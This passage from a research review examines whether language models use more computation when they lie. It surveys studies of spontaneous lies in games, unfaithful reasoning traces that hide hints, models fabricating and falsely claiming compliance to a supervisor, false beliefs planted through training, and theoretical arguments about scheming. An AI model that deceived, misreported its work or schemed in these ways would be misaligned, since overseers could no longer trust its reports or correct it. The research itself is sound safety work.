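| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

If models needed more deliberation to arrive at a lie, deceptive turning points should come later than honest ones. They came later in GPT-OSS-20B but earlier in the Llama model, and there was almost no difference in the two Qwen models. These positions are relative to the length of each trace, so total length could still differ, but they suggest that deciding to deceive isn't generally slower than deciding to be honest.

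GPT-OSS-20B often turned sharply toward honesty and seldom toward deception, as we would expect if it leans toward deception from the start in these settings and has to change direction to answer honestly. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model seems to show the reverse. If this reading is right, honesty may be the default for some models and incentives but not others.

The labels are based on the state of the game and don't test what the model knew. In a maze setting, where the guide earns money for each instruction, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive. A small model could easily give such a move because it misread the maze.

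Pairs like these would make a good test of whether spontaneous lies take more tokens, because the prompt is identical. The turning points would also help, by separating the tokens used to reach a decision from the later tokens used to carry it out. If lies had more tokens after the turning point than truths from the same prompt, the difficulty of the decision would be a much less likely cause of the extra tokens.

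### Shorter reasoning before an inconsistent answer

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) report what looks like the opposite result in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*. They gave 16 models puzzles about who can contact whom. Each puzzle lists facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" in random order, and the model has to say whether a chain of contacts connects one given person to another. In a "broken" puzzle, one link in the chain is missing, so the answer is no. The model then gets an easier question in the same conversation, about a section of the chain that is half as long and has the same missing link.

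Wu and colleagues treat the model's answer to the easier question as its belief. They count it as deceptive behavior when the model gets the hard question wrong and the easier one right. They also examined the reasoning traces of two Qwen3 models and compared their lengths, probably in characters, the unit they use for their examples. "Reversed" puzzles ask whether one person *cannot* contact the other.

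| People in puzzle | Wording | Hard question, all answers | Hard question, inconsistent answers | Easier question, inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Normal | 6,265 | 3,168 | 4,395 |
| 10 | Reversed | 6,040 | 5,450 | 11,380 |
| 20 | Normal | 18,445 | 13,288 | 17,170 |
| 20 | Reversed | 15,879 | 13,756 | 15,382 |
| 40 | Normal | 29,337 | 6,484 | 24,865 |
| 40 | Reversed | 25,648 | 24,856 | 22,716 |
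| 80 | Normal | 35,813 | 15,186 | 29,084 |
| 80 | Reversed | 31,872 | 25,798 | 29,709 |

When the model's two answers were inconsistent, it had usually written less on the hard question than on the easier one. Wu and colleagues say this held at every puzzle size, but the reversed puzzles with 40 people are an exception. Comparing the third and fourth columns is more useful because it holds the type of question constant. In all eight rows, the trace was 3 to 78 percent shorter when the answer was inconsistent.

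If these answers are lies, then lying is associated with less reasoning, but they may well be mistakes. In one example, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model listed a link that wasn't among the facts, marked it "given" and concluded in 3,130 characters that the chain was complete. On the easier question, it wrote 19,033 characters and got the right answer. This looks like carelessness on the first question and a more careful check on the second. The second answer shows that the model could find the gap, but not that it had found it the first time.

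Wu and colleagues recognize that inconsistency alone can't separate deception from a lack of ability, so they add a score for "deceptive intention":

$$\rho = \frac{1}{2}\log\left(\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{complete})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{broken})} \times \frac{P(\text{no} \mid \text{complete, reversed})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{broken, reversed})}\right)$$

Each $P$ is the share of correct answers to one kind of puzzle. The score is zero if the model does equally well on complete and broken chains, and positive if it tends to answer that chains are complete. Across models, the size of this score rose with the rate of inconsistent answers, and Wu and colleagues take the two together as strong evidence of deception.

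However, careless reading would produce the same combination of scores. A model that skims a long list and assumes the missing link is there will do well on complete chains and badly on broken ones, which gives a high intention score. It will also get the easier question right when it reads more carefully, which counts as deceptive behavior. Neither score requires the model to know the truth when it gives the false answer, so these results provide little evidence about how much extra computation a lie takes.

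### Why the same study speaks of greater load

Wu and colleagues also conclude that deceptive answers involve "greater cognitive load" than correct ones. This conclusion rests mainly on a different comparison from the one that found shorter traces, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The comparison uses only complete chains from the smaller Qwen3 model and sorts them by whether the answer was right. In all eight groups that contained wrong answers, the traces for those answers were longer, by between 13 and 100 percent.

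No follow-up question tested what the model knew in these cases. The comparison is between wrong and right answers, and honest mistakes also tend to have long traces, as *BARREL* found with ordinary multiple-choice questions.

Both patterns make sense if length depends on when the model stops searching. On a complete chain, a model that follows every link reaches the last person and can stop. A model that loses its way keeps looking for another route, as one of the quoted traces does, and gives up after a long search. On a broken chain, a model that wrongly steps over the gap reaches the end quickly, while one that notices the gap may recheck the list to make sure it hasn't missed anything. Wrong answers would then be long on complete chains and short on broken ones, even without any lying.

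With 80 people, the wrong answers on complete chains had longer traces than the correct ones, but mentioned only about 72 percent of the names in the puzzle, compared with 95 percent. In the quoted trace, the model falsely claimed to have checked every path, and it would be worth knowing whether it had any record of the paths it skipped. But a longer trace with more gaps looks more like a failed search than the effort of inventing a plausible story.

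### Longer reasoning can change the answer

The length of a model's reasoning trace can also affect whether it chooses to deceive. *Think Before You Lie* tested this by controlling how long models reasoned before they chose between an honest and a deceptive option in a moral dilemma. In one dilemma, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models answered either immediately or after 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning.

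Models favored honesty about 80 percent of the time when they answered immediately. Longer reasoning generally raised that share, though the length of reasoning made almost no difference in Gemini 3 Flash.

The models in this experiment only recommended an action, so they didn't lie to anybody. A model that openly advises someone to keep quiet about a colleague's work, for example, has said nothing false. The results are therefore about choosing dishonesty, and they may not apply to a model that has to say something false itself.

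The researchers also tracked the model's choice through its reasoning trace by making it answer after every sentence. In a small Gemma model, runs of sentences that favored deception were shorter than runs that favored honesty, and traces that ended in deception switched sides more often. Deceptive choices also appeared later and took longer to become final. The researchers used cases where reasoning had changed the model's immediate answer, equally often in each direction.

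This isn't necessarily evidence that deception takes more reasoning. Models often reached their final choice long before they stopped writing, so a choice that settles late doesn't have to make the whole trace longer. The models also don't appear to build a case for deception in the text. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the decisions of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from traces cut off just before the decision. It was right about 97 percent of the time when Gemma went on to recommend honesty, but only 53 percent of the time when Gemma went on to recommend deception.

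Deceptive choices also flipped more often than honest ones when the researchers paraphrased the dilemma, sampled a new trace or added random noise to the hidden states. *Think Before You Lie* attributes this to deceptive answers occupying smaller regions of the model's internal space. On this account, each reasoning token shifts the model's hidden state a little, so a long trace tends to move it out of those regions and into honest ones. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the researchers blended pairs of hidden states that led to the same choice. The choice held along all 192 paths between honest states, but along only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones.

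Some of the difference in flip rates could arise simply because whichever answer is rarer tends to flip more often. Suppose a model always chooses honesty in 80 of 100 dilemmas and is evenly split on the other 20. On the first try, it makes 90 honest choices and 10 deceptive ones. All 10 deceptive choices come from the evenly split dilemmas, so half of them flip on a second try. Only 10 of the 90 honest choices come from those dilemmas, so about 6 percent flip. This objection applies less to the comparison of runs within a trace, which used equal numbers of changes in each direction.

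Whatever the mechanism, this effect could hide the extra tokens that a lie takes. Suppose each lie takes 100 more tokens to tell, but long deliberation also makes the model less likely to lie. The remaining lies will mostly come from short deliberations, so their traces could be shorter on average than those of the truths. Someone who only counted tokens might conclude that lying takes less computation. Token counts could instead exaggerate the computation that lying takes if deliberation leads a model toward deception, as it may have in Taylor and Bergen's games. The versions of Qwen3 and Mistral trained to reason misstated their moves in Matching Pennies much more often than their ordinary counterparts.

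### Are traces longer when they hide a hint?

Another group of studies measures the length of traces that leave something out. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favors option B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. If it doesn't, they call the trace unfaithful, because it omits something that affected the answer.

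*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39 percent. It also reports that both models' unfaithful traces, which left out the hint, were longer than their faithful ones. This is surprising because a longer trace has more room to mention the hint.

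Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions, and found no consistent relation between trace length and faithfulness. GPT-OSS-120B had a median trace of 951 tokens and acknowledged the hint in 85 percent of the cases where it mattered. Seed-1.6-Flash wrote about as much, 993 tokens, but acknowledged the hint in only 40 percent of such cases. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model wrote 3,818 tokens and acknowledged the hint 57 percent of the time, while a 32-billion-parameter one wrote 3,290 and acknowledged it 81 percent of the time.

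These results are compatible because they answer different questions. Chen and Benton's group compared traces from the same model, while Young compared one model's typical trace length with another's. Even if everyone talked more when hiding something, talkative people wouldn't necessarily hide more. The comparison within a model is the relevant one for whether dishonesty takes more computation.

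Even so, an unfaithful trace isn't necessarily a lie. It can leave out the hint without saying anything false, and nobody asked the model what had influenced it. The model may also be unable to detect the hint's effect, just as people often can't say why they preferred one product to another.

It is harder to tell whether the answer itself is a lie. If the model answers correctly without the hint and incorrectly with it, the false answer fits our working definition of a lie. But a professor's opinion is evidence, so the model may have come to believe the false answer, which would make it an honest mistake.

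Unfaithful traces might also be longer because they occur more often on hard questions, without any effort to conceal the hint. On a hard question, a model may write a long analysis, remain unsure and gradually come to favor the hinted option without mentioning the hint. On an easy question, it may be so confident in its own answer that it switches only when it openly decides to trust the hint, which takes a sentence. Comparing faithful and unfaithful traces on the same question would test this explanation.

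Faithfulness is difficult to measure. Young judged the same traces with two methods and got overall acknowledgment rates of 70 and 83 percent. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75 percent, nearly twice the earlier one, perhaps because the hints were more explicit. A difference in length between faithful and unfaithful traces doesn't mean much if researchers can't agree on which traces are faithful.

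### Which way does each study point?

Taylor and Bergen's study comes closest to a direct answer, because its models had the facts, were free to choose what to say, and could gain from a false message. Its results suggest that models reason longer when they lie spontaneously, but this finding was post hoc, and the choice of game could explain it. The other studies measure something related to lying, and their results conflict on whether it comes with longer or shorter reasoning traces.

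| Study | What it compared | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Bergen | Traces before false and true messages in games | Longer before false messages |
| Merrill and Srivastava | Turning points in honest and deceptive traces from the same prompt | No consistent difference in position |
| Wu and colleagues, broken chains | Inconsistent answers and all answers to the same kind of puzzle | Shorter for inconsistent answers |
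| Wu and colleagues, complete chains | Wrong and right answers | Longer for wrong answers |
| *Think Before You Lie* | Choices after different amounts of reasoning | More reasoning generally leads to more honesty, though deceptive choices settle later |
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | Traces that hid or mentioned a hint, within each of two models | Longer when the trace hid the hint |
| Young | Typical trace length and rate of acknowledgment across 12 models | No consistent relation |

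## What happens when a false story must be kept up over many turns?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from single answers. Morales and colleagues even cleared the models' memory after every question, so no lie had to fit an earlier one. In the freight case, every later answer has to agree with the first answer of "Tuesday."

When a model keeps up a false story over many turns, each answer might take more computation than the last, because it has to be consistent with more earlier answers. Or the lie might take almost no extra computation after the first answer, because the model can copy that answer.

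### Why the cost might rise

Suppose a story is made of separate claims, and any two of them could clash. The second claim has to fit one earlier claim, the third has to fit two, and the $n$th has to fit $n-1$. The number of pairs that have to agree is

$$1 + 2 + \dots + (n-1) = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A story with 10 claims contains 45 pairs of claims, and a story with 20 contains 190. If the model had to check every pair, each new claim would require more checks than the last, and a story twice as long would require about four times as many.

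Some contradictions appear only when three statements are put together. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) found these in interviews with simulated people. One simulated person named the spouse on their marriage certificate, later said that this spouse had died in 2004, and later still dated the certificate to 2018. Any two of these statements can be true together, so checking claims in pairs would miss the contradiction. Twenty claims make 1,140 groups of three to check.

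An honest model has to be consistent too, but most of its consistency takes no extra work. If the record is accurate, its facts already fit together, and so do answers taken from it. The lying model takes the driver's name and the route from the record but the date from the false story, so these may not match.

Since the arithmetic per token is fixed, a rising cost would have to appear as longer reasoning traces, later settling or more contradictions.

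The model may also have a shortcut. The freight lie moves the departure from Thursday to Tuesday, so a model could simply move the loading, the signature and the arrival two days earlier as well. Each answer would then take one small subtraction, however long the conversation got. This rule fails only when the customer mentions something the company can't change, such as the public tracking page.

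### Why the cost might fall

When the customer asks again what day the shipment left, the model's earlier false answer, "Tuesday," is already in the conversation. Attention can copy it from there with the same number of operations it would need to copy a true date.

After five answers that mention the date, the conversation may contain the false date, Tuesday, five times and the true date, Thursday, only once, in the briefing. By then the false date could be easier to produce than the true one, much as rehearsing a particular lie seems to make it easier for people to tell.

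The honest model can also copy its earlier answers, so the computation it uses should fall too. If both models mostly copy during a long conversation, the difference in computation between them should shrink toward zero.

### The shipment, question by question

Whether the gap grows or shrinks probably depends on what the customer asks. The freight conversation might go like this, with invented details for the excuse.

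| Customer's question | Honest copy | Lying copy | What the lie adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did it leave? | Thursday, from the record | Tuesday, from the order | Replacing the true date |
| Which day did the driver sign for it? | Thursday, from the record | Tuesday, to match its first answer | One inference, or a copy |
| Why does tracking show nothing before Friday? | The first scan came the day after departure | The depot's scanner was broken | An invention, which later answers must also fit |
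| The trip takes four days. Will it arrive on Saturday? | No, on Monday | Yes | Nothing, as the sum is equally hard |
| Can you confirm the departure date? | Thursday | Tuesday | Almost nothing |
| My other parcel was scanned there on Wednesday. How? | The question doesn't come up | Perhaps there were two scanners | A second invention, which has to fit the first |

The lie would take less computation each turn if a trusting customer kept asking for confirmation, and more if the customer were suspicious. Natural conversations are a poor way to measure this because the lie can change which questions the model gets. The customer asks the last question only because the model gave a false excuse, and it is harder than any question the honest model gets. The lying model's trace would be longer at that point partly because the question is harder.

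### When the software deletes earlier reasoning

What happens depends largely on whether the model can still see its reasoning from earlier turns. Before each turn, software called a chat template lays out the conversation as one long text for the model, and many templates leave out the old reasoning. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report that the template for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 always removes it, the one for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 removes it by default, and the one for Moonshot's Kimi K3 always keeps it.

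Suppose the freight model blames the broken scanner in its visible answer and also chooses a repair time in its trace, in case the customer asks. If the template keeps the trace, the model can reuse that time later. Otherwise, it has to invent a repair time again when it needs one. A different time wouldn't contradict anything the model has told the customer, but the model has to do the work twice.

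A lying model could plan the complete false story before its first answer and then refer to that plan in later turns. The lie would then take a lot of computation at the first turn and little afterward, but only if the plan stays in the context. When the traces are removed, the lying model has to work out its position again at every turn from the briefing and its visible answers. The honest model loses its traces too, but it can go back to the record, where the facts are already arranged.

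So removing traces should keep the computation needed for a planned story from falling as far as it otherwise would. But keeping them also adds computation, because every later token has to attend to them. If each honest trace has 400 tokens and each lying trace has 800, the lying copy has 4,000 more tokens in its context after ten turns. That is close to the ratio Morales and colleagues found in GPT-OSS-120B. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the extra context adds about 2.1 billion operations to every later token, or 13 percent of the fixed work, even when the model is only writing "yes." Removing the traces eliminates this difference.

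When the company has ordered the lie, the order stays in the briefing, but when the model chose to lie by itself, the trace may have been the only record of that choice. Without the trace, the model would see its own "Tuesday" at the next turn alongside a record with "Thursday", with nothing to explain the mismatch. It might treat the earlier answer as a mistake and correct it. It might also repeat "Tuesday" just because it is in the conversation. It would then be keeping up a false story without deciding again to deceive anyone.

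### How well do models keep a story straight?

If models repeated their earlier lies automatically, they would rarely drop one. Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, using models from 2024, which are well behind current ones. They told the models to deceive consistently throughout a conversation and asked them trivia, translation and math questions. After a deceptive first answer, the model wrote about something unrelated and then answered a follow-up question. For trivia, the follow-up was the first question reworded. For translation and math, it was a new question that built on the false answer.

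With the order in its system prompt, OpenAI's o1 gave deceptive answers to 91 percent of the follow-up questions, and 75 percent of those answers were consistent with its first lie, so about 68 percent of its original lies were followed by a second lie consistent with the first. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B gave deceptive answers to only 7 to 8 percent of follow-ups, although their earlier false answers were still in the conversation.

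Those two models could have copied their earlier lie, but that wasn't enough to make them keep it up. They may have lost track of the instruction to lie during the unrelated task, as some people seem to do in laboratory lying tests when no cue reminds them. Copying can therefore reduce computation only if the model is still trying to lie. The experiment can't show whether it does, because it has just one follow-up and scores only the answers. An answer from o1 that matched its first lie could have taken a hundred reasoning tokens or several thousand.

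Kim and colleagues ran much longer conversations, of 50 turns each. The first ten turns were questions about topics like age, work and family, and the other 40 were follow-ups based on the answers so far. At the end, the interviewer asked the first ten questions again. The researchers interviewed ten simulated people from each of eight systems, along with 63 real people who answered about their own lives.

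| Who answered | Turns that contradicted earlier ones | Turns with a substantive answer | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 6% | 86% | 94% |
| Nemotron Personas | 3% | 71% | 93% |
| Li and colleagues' personas | 3% | 60% | 98% |
| DeepPersona | 2% | 62% | 89% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 2% | 38% | 95% |
| Human Simulacra | 12% | 74% | 83% |
| Character.ai | 25% | 81% | 46% |
| Consistent LLM | 4% | 20% | 14% |
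| OpenCharacter | 46% | 11% | 14% |

People contradicted themselves in 6 percent of turns while telling the truth, so a contradiction on its own is weak evidence of a false story. Five of the eight systems contradicted themselves less often than people did, but all five also gave fewer substantive answers. Evading every question avoids contradictions, so counting only contradictions could make a model that says very little look like one that keeps a detailed story straight.

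The repeated questions come closest to testing copying, because the first answers were still in the context. Most systems repeated their answers about as reliably as people did. Three did not, and one of them changed a birth year from 1999 to 1944. Copying an earlier answer seems easy for many systems but isn't guaranteed.

In most of the systems, consistency also fell slightly as the number of turns grew, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the history filling much of the model's context. When interviews stayed on one topic throughout, the score for internal consistency, which combines avoiding contradictions with giving real answers, fell from an average of 0.69 to between 0.59 and 0.64. The personas from Character.ai and Human Simulacra kept answering but made up details that their profiles didn't contain, and then contradicted them. Personas with broader profiles did better. This fits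 the idea that inventing details is the demanding part, but the evidence comes from one persona per system.

None of these simulated people were lying in the sense used here, because the researchers told them to answer sincerely and the model had no true life story to hold back. Their answers show how hard it is to keep up an invented story, but not how much computation it takes. A persona that contradicted itself twice as often in the second half of an interview might have used either more computation or less in that half.

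### Stories that grow

The freight model begins with its whole lie, but other false stories start small. *LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 14 linked tasks for a start-up company, such as estimating a market and planning a product launch. A second model acted as supervisor and gave feedback, and the researchers added pressures such as lost data or an impatient investor. A third model then read the full history and marked where the tested model had deceived its supervisor. It flagged 21 percent of exchanges for Claude Sonnet 4, the lowest rate, and 79 percent for an early-2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, the highest.

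Xu and colleagues describe "chains of deception," in which a model departs slightly from its instructions and, if nobody corrects it, eventually fabricates information. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give an identifier for each document it cited. The model kept failing to do so, then claimed to have fully accepted the requirement while still citing incorrectly.

The auditor found 7.1 percent more deceptive cases when it could read the history than when it could read only the single step after each pressure event. Some of the extra cases were omissions or misstatements that came several turns after the event. Not all of the extra cases are necessarily real, because an auditor with more to read has more chances to raise a false alarm.

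These results suggest that the size of a false story can change during a conversation, which would complicate any measurement of the extra computation it requires. If a model reasons for longer at task 12 than at task 2, the extra reasoning may go toward protecting an old lie or telling three new ones. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it has no measure of the worker's computation. Its labels also come from a model's reading of the text, which doesn't establish what the worker knew.

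### How a deceiver talks

Some models may reduce the number of claims they have to keep consistent by being evasive. If a liar makes 10 claims where an honest speaker would make 20, only 45 pairs of claims have to agree, instead of 190.

In *RogueAI*, a game that Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) ran at an Italian science festival, visitors questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 about an incident such as a hacked email account. One copy had to be truthful, while the other played the culprit and was free to lie. Visitors could ask each copy up to four questions and then had to choose which one to shut off.

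| Per answer | Truthful copy | Deceptive copy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers with a hedge such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Questions back to the player | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The signs of deception were more in the style of the answers than in their content. The deceptive copy gave slightly shorter answers, hedged more and asked three times as many questions back. A simple statistical model using these features and the number of ellipses identified the deceptive copy in 75.6 percent of the 415 completed games. Players identified it in 56.6 percent, and those who used all eight questions did no better than average. Most players asked both copies nearly the same questions, and many pressed them on facts or accused one directly.

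GPT-4.1 doesn't write a reasoning trace, so its visible answer accounts for nearly all the tokens it generates. If the number of tokens is proportional to the number of words, the deceptive copy did about 6 percent less computation per answer, probably because evasive answers contain less detail. Morales and colleagues found the opposite in reasoning models. A false story can be harder to tell and still take fewer tokens if the model responds to the difficulty by saying less.

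However, the two copies had different things to describe. In the email case, the truthful copy had been doing routine checks, so it had an innocent account to give. The deceptive copy didn't have to lie in every answer, and nobody checked which answers were false. Candussio and colleagues also report averages over all answers rather than a trend from the first to the fourth. They point out that an open model would have let them trace what happened inside the network.

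The party game Werewolf, in which a few players are secretly wolves and the others try to vote them out, allows longer deceptions. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 150 games played in Chinese by 12 models. They compared 1,394 public statements by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers, leaving out roles with special powers. After adjustment for the model and the length of the statement, wolves used more words that express certainty and more that express uncertainty. A detector that checked only for hesitant language, or only for overconfident language, would miss one of these two differences.

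Wolves also used more emotionally intense language. On a scale from 0 (no difference between the groups) to 1 (complete separation), the gap grew from 0.12 in the first round to 0.20 from the third round on. This growth is weak evidence that strain builds up as the deception continues, for two reasons. First, the effect depends almost entirely on one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence," and it correlates only weakly with how emotional human raters found the statements. Second, the later rounds include only the wolves that had survived. If clumsy wolves leave early, the average changes from round to round even if no individual wolf behaves differently.

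Cui and colleagues didn't check whether any statement was true, and a player's role doesn't settle this, because wolves can state facts and villagers can be wrong. Their results describe how models speak when their role gives them something to hide, but not how much computation that takes.

### No measurement of the cost over time

All these studies examine what models say. Literature searches found no study that measured reasoning tokens, entropy or hidden states turn by turn while a model kept up a lie, so neither prediction has been tested directly.

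Some studies come close to addressing this question. Huan and colleagues include conversations of several turns among their lying scenarios, but their evidence about where a lie forms comes from the tokens just before a single answer. Yang and colleagues follow hidden states from layer to layer rather than from turn to turn. *Think Before You Lie* found that deceptive choices are less stable than honest ones within one answer, but it leaves open whether this instability builds up across turns.

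Researchers can track a model's hidden states over many turns. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) does this during a reasoning task, including measuring how sharply the path of those states bends, and uses the results to steer the conversation as it happens. One of its measures behaves differently from task to task, so a study of lying would have to compare conversations about the same task.

There is also reason to expect that earlier turns matter. In one model that Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained probes on, a probe had a 63 percent chance of scoring a false denial above an honest one. That chance rose to 93 percent when the previous turn showed the behavior that the model was denying.

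### A test with identical conversations

The experiment proposed here measures any extra computation needed to sustain a falsehood by giving every model the same visible conversation and changing only the private information it is given. If one model lied and another told the truth in separate conversations, the conversations would soon differ, making it hard to isolate the effect of lying at each turn. The lying model would get different follow-up questions, give shorter answers and perhaps be caught.

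The private briefing lists facts about the shipment in two columns. In the left column, the shipment leaves on Tuesday, the driver signs for it on Tuesday and the depot's scanner is out of order until Friday. In the right column, it leaves on Thursday, the driver signs on Thursday and the scanner works all week. The model's instructions are always to answer from the left column. Only the headings change:

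- **True story.** The left column is the final record, and the right column is a withdrawn draft.
- **False story.** The left column is the withdrawn draft, and the right column is the final record.
- **Known fiction.** The headings are the same as for the false story, but the briefing adds that the person asking wrote the draft, knows that it is wrong and only wants to hear it recited.

The other two briefings need a neutral sentence of the same length about the person asking. All three versions then contain the same two conflicting sets of facts in the same order, and the customer's 20 questions and the model's 20 answers match word for word. The versions differ in whether an answer such as "It left on Tuesday" is true, a lie or a recital.

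Earlier studies have done parts of this. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared identical denials of a hidden goal from two models, only one of which had the goal and was therefore lying. But those two models were trained differently, whereas here a single model would read different briefings. Cui and colleagues showed six models the same public part of a Werewolf game and privately made them villagers or wolves. The wolves' language expressed more certainty, even when they had been told to talk like villagers. But that test changed the model's identity and goal together, and it measured only the text the model wrote.

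Because the answers are fixed, the number of visible tokens can't differ. Researchers could instead run an open model over the script and record the entropy and settling depth at each important word, such as "Tuesday" or "Saturday." They could also let the model write a reasoning trace before each answer, count the trace's tokens, then delete it and insert the scripted answer. This is close to what happens in models whose templates remove old traces. Keeping the traces would make the contexts differ between versions, so that needs a separate run.

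The result of interest is the slope, meaning how fast each cost changes from turn to turn. For the true and false stories, a simple model of a cost $C$ at turn $t$ is

$$C_t = a + b\,(t-1) + g\,F + d\,F\,(t-1) + \varepsilon$$

where $F$ is 1 for the false story and 0 for the true one, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. The term $b$ covers whatever makes later turns of any conversation more or less expensive. The gap at the first turn is $g$, and $d$ is the amount by which the gap changes with each further turn. The order of the questions should vary between runs as far as the story allows, because otherwise a hard question near the end could look like a rising cost.

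An invented example shows why the change from turn to turn matters. Suppose the false story takes 100 extra reasoning tokens at the first turn. If that number grows by 10 each turn, the story takes 3,900 extra tokens over 20 turns. If it shrinks by 5 each turn, the total is 1,050. An experiment that asked only single questions would find 100 extra tokens in both cases.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
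|---|---|
| The gap between false and true grows | Fitting answers to the story takes more and more work |
| The gap shrinks toward zero | The model increasingly copies its earlier answers |
| The gap stays the same | The model repeats a fixed step every turn, such as working out its instructions |
| The known fiction costs as much as the false story | The cost comes from contradicting the record, not from misleading someone |
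| Only the false story costs more | Deceiving someone has a cost of its own |

The researchers would also have to check whether the model is still lying. At several points, they could copy the conversation and, in the copy, ask the model neutrally when the shipment left. If it answers "Thursday" after the first turn but "Tuesday" after the fifteenth, the false story may have replaced the true one in its context. If so, a later drop in extra computation wouldn't show that lying had come to require less of it.

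Some traces will end in a refusal or a confession instead of the scripted answer. Studies should include these traces, because models may abandon the story where it is hardest to maintain. Leaving them out would then make lying look easier in later turns than it is. Studies should also report the share of traces that break with the story at each turn as a separate result.

The model might treat scripted answers as somebody else's words because it didn't write them. The researchers could reduce this problem by having the model write the scripts, half while telling the true story and half while telling the false one, and then using every script with all three briefings.

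The design also excludes invention, because every answer has to be true under one of the briefings. The briefing therefore has to supply every detail, and the lying model never has to make up an excuse. If the customer asked who repaired the scanner and neither column had a name, an honest model would answer "I don't know," and the conversations would no longer match. Measuring any extra computation that invention requires would take a second experiment in which the models write their own answers to the same questions and the new claims in each answer are counted.

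## Would a model trained to lie still pay a cost?

The freight model gets its lie from the briefing, so it has to work out each false answer as the questions come in. The company could instead train a model on the lie in advance. If deliveries take four days but the training includes thousands of conversations in which the answer is two, the model may end up producing "two days" as directly as it names Paris as the capital of France.

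### Working out a lie or looking it up

A model computes a lie if it combines the question with a reason to answer falsely and then produces something other than the truth. Huan and colleagues traced instructed lies of this kind to a few attention heads. A model that has stored a lie may not need to combine the question with a reason to lie, because the question can lead straight to the false answer.

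But training can store a falsehood so thoroughly that it stops being a lie. If the model outputs "two days" for everyone who asks, the answer is just an error. It is a lie only if the model still uses the true figure in some settings, such as when it plans the drivers' shifts.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly training can plant a falsehood. They trained models on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that presented a false claim as fact, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions. The extra reasoning made almost no difference. In one trace, the model mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. In related tests, a Llama model given a falsehood only in its prompt often abandoned it when challenged.

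Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for the conflict inside an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used a refinement of the logit lens to count how often words like "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the middle layers. These words surfaced often when a model without special training had a false fact in its prompt, but rarely in a model trained on documents asserting that fact, although that model still flagged other falsehoods. The model without this training usually wouldn't accept the false fact, so the researchers ran it on another model's answers, which could have made the words surface more often. However, the results were similar when the models only read the prompt.

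They also trained a single model to accept whatever fact appeared in a special tag in its prompt. The share of answers that used a new false fact without citing the prompt rose from 9 percent before training to 86 percent after training on 10,000 facts, and the internal signs of falsity nearly disappeared. Training might therefore remove the conflict even for falsehoods the model wasn't trained on. But unlike the freight briefing, the tag didn't include the true version, and a model that fully accepts the tagged fact is mistaken rather than lying.

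### Why deception might take extra steps

Some researchers have hoped that training could favor honesty by favoring fast computation. They worry mainly about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the extra reasoning this takes. A schemer has to work out that it should behave well, and keep checking whether to stop. If it sabotages its work in the meantime, it also has to avoid getting caught and keep its cover stories consistent.

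Carlsmith gives a rough estimate for the first of these. If a network can do up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to play along takes ten, the decision uses

$$\frac{10}{10{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

of the available computation. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of a schemer's simpler goal, which might save 0.0001 percent of the parameters. But both effects could easily disappear among the other influences on training. A model might also store the decision instead of making it again each time, which would replace extra steps with extra storage. It would be harder to store the answer to whether the time has come, because that answer can change.

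Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) takes up a problem that Paul Christiano had posed in *Open question*. A minimal circuit is the smallest network of logic gates that can do a task. A deceptive program has to check whether it is still in training, and an honest program can skip that check, so the smallest or fastest program should be honest. Hubinger's counterexample has three steps:

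1. For some varied sets of tasks, the fastest method may be to search for a good strategy for each task and then run it.
2. The fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest strategy. On at least one task, it might find a deceptive one.
3. If a single larger task includes all the others, its minimal circuit has to contain the same search, so it will sometimes run the deceptive strategy.

A commenter objected that a circuit could skip the search and store the right actions in a lookup table. Hubinger replied that the table would require too many resources as the number of tasks grew. A lookup table could also store lies, and it can return a false entry as quickly as a true one, so pressure for speed would not favor honesty on the questions the table covers.

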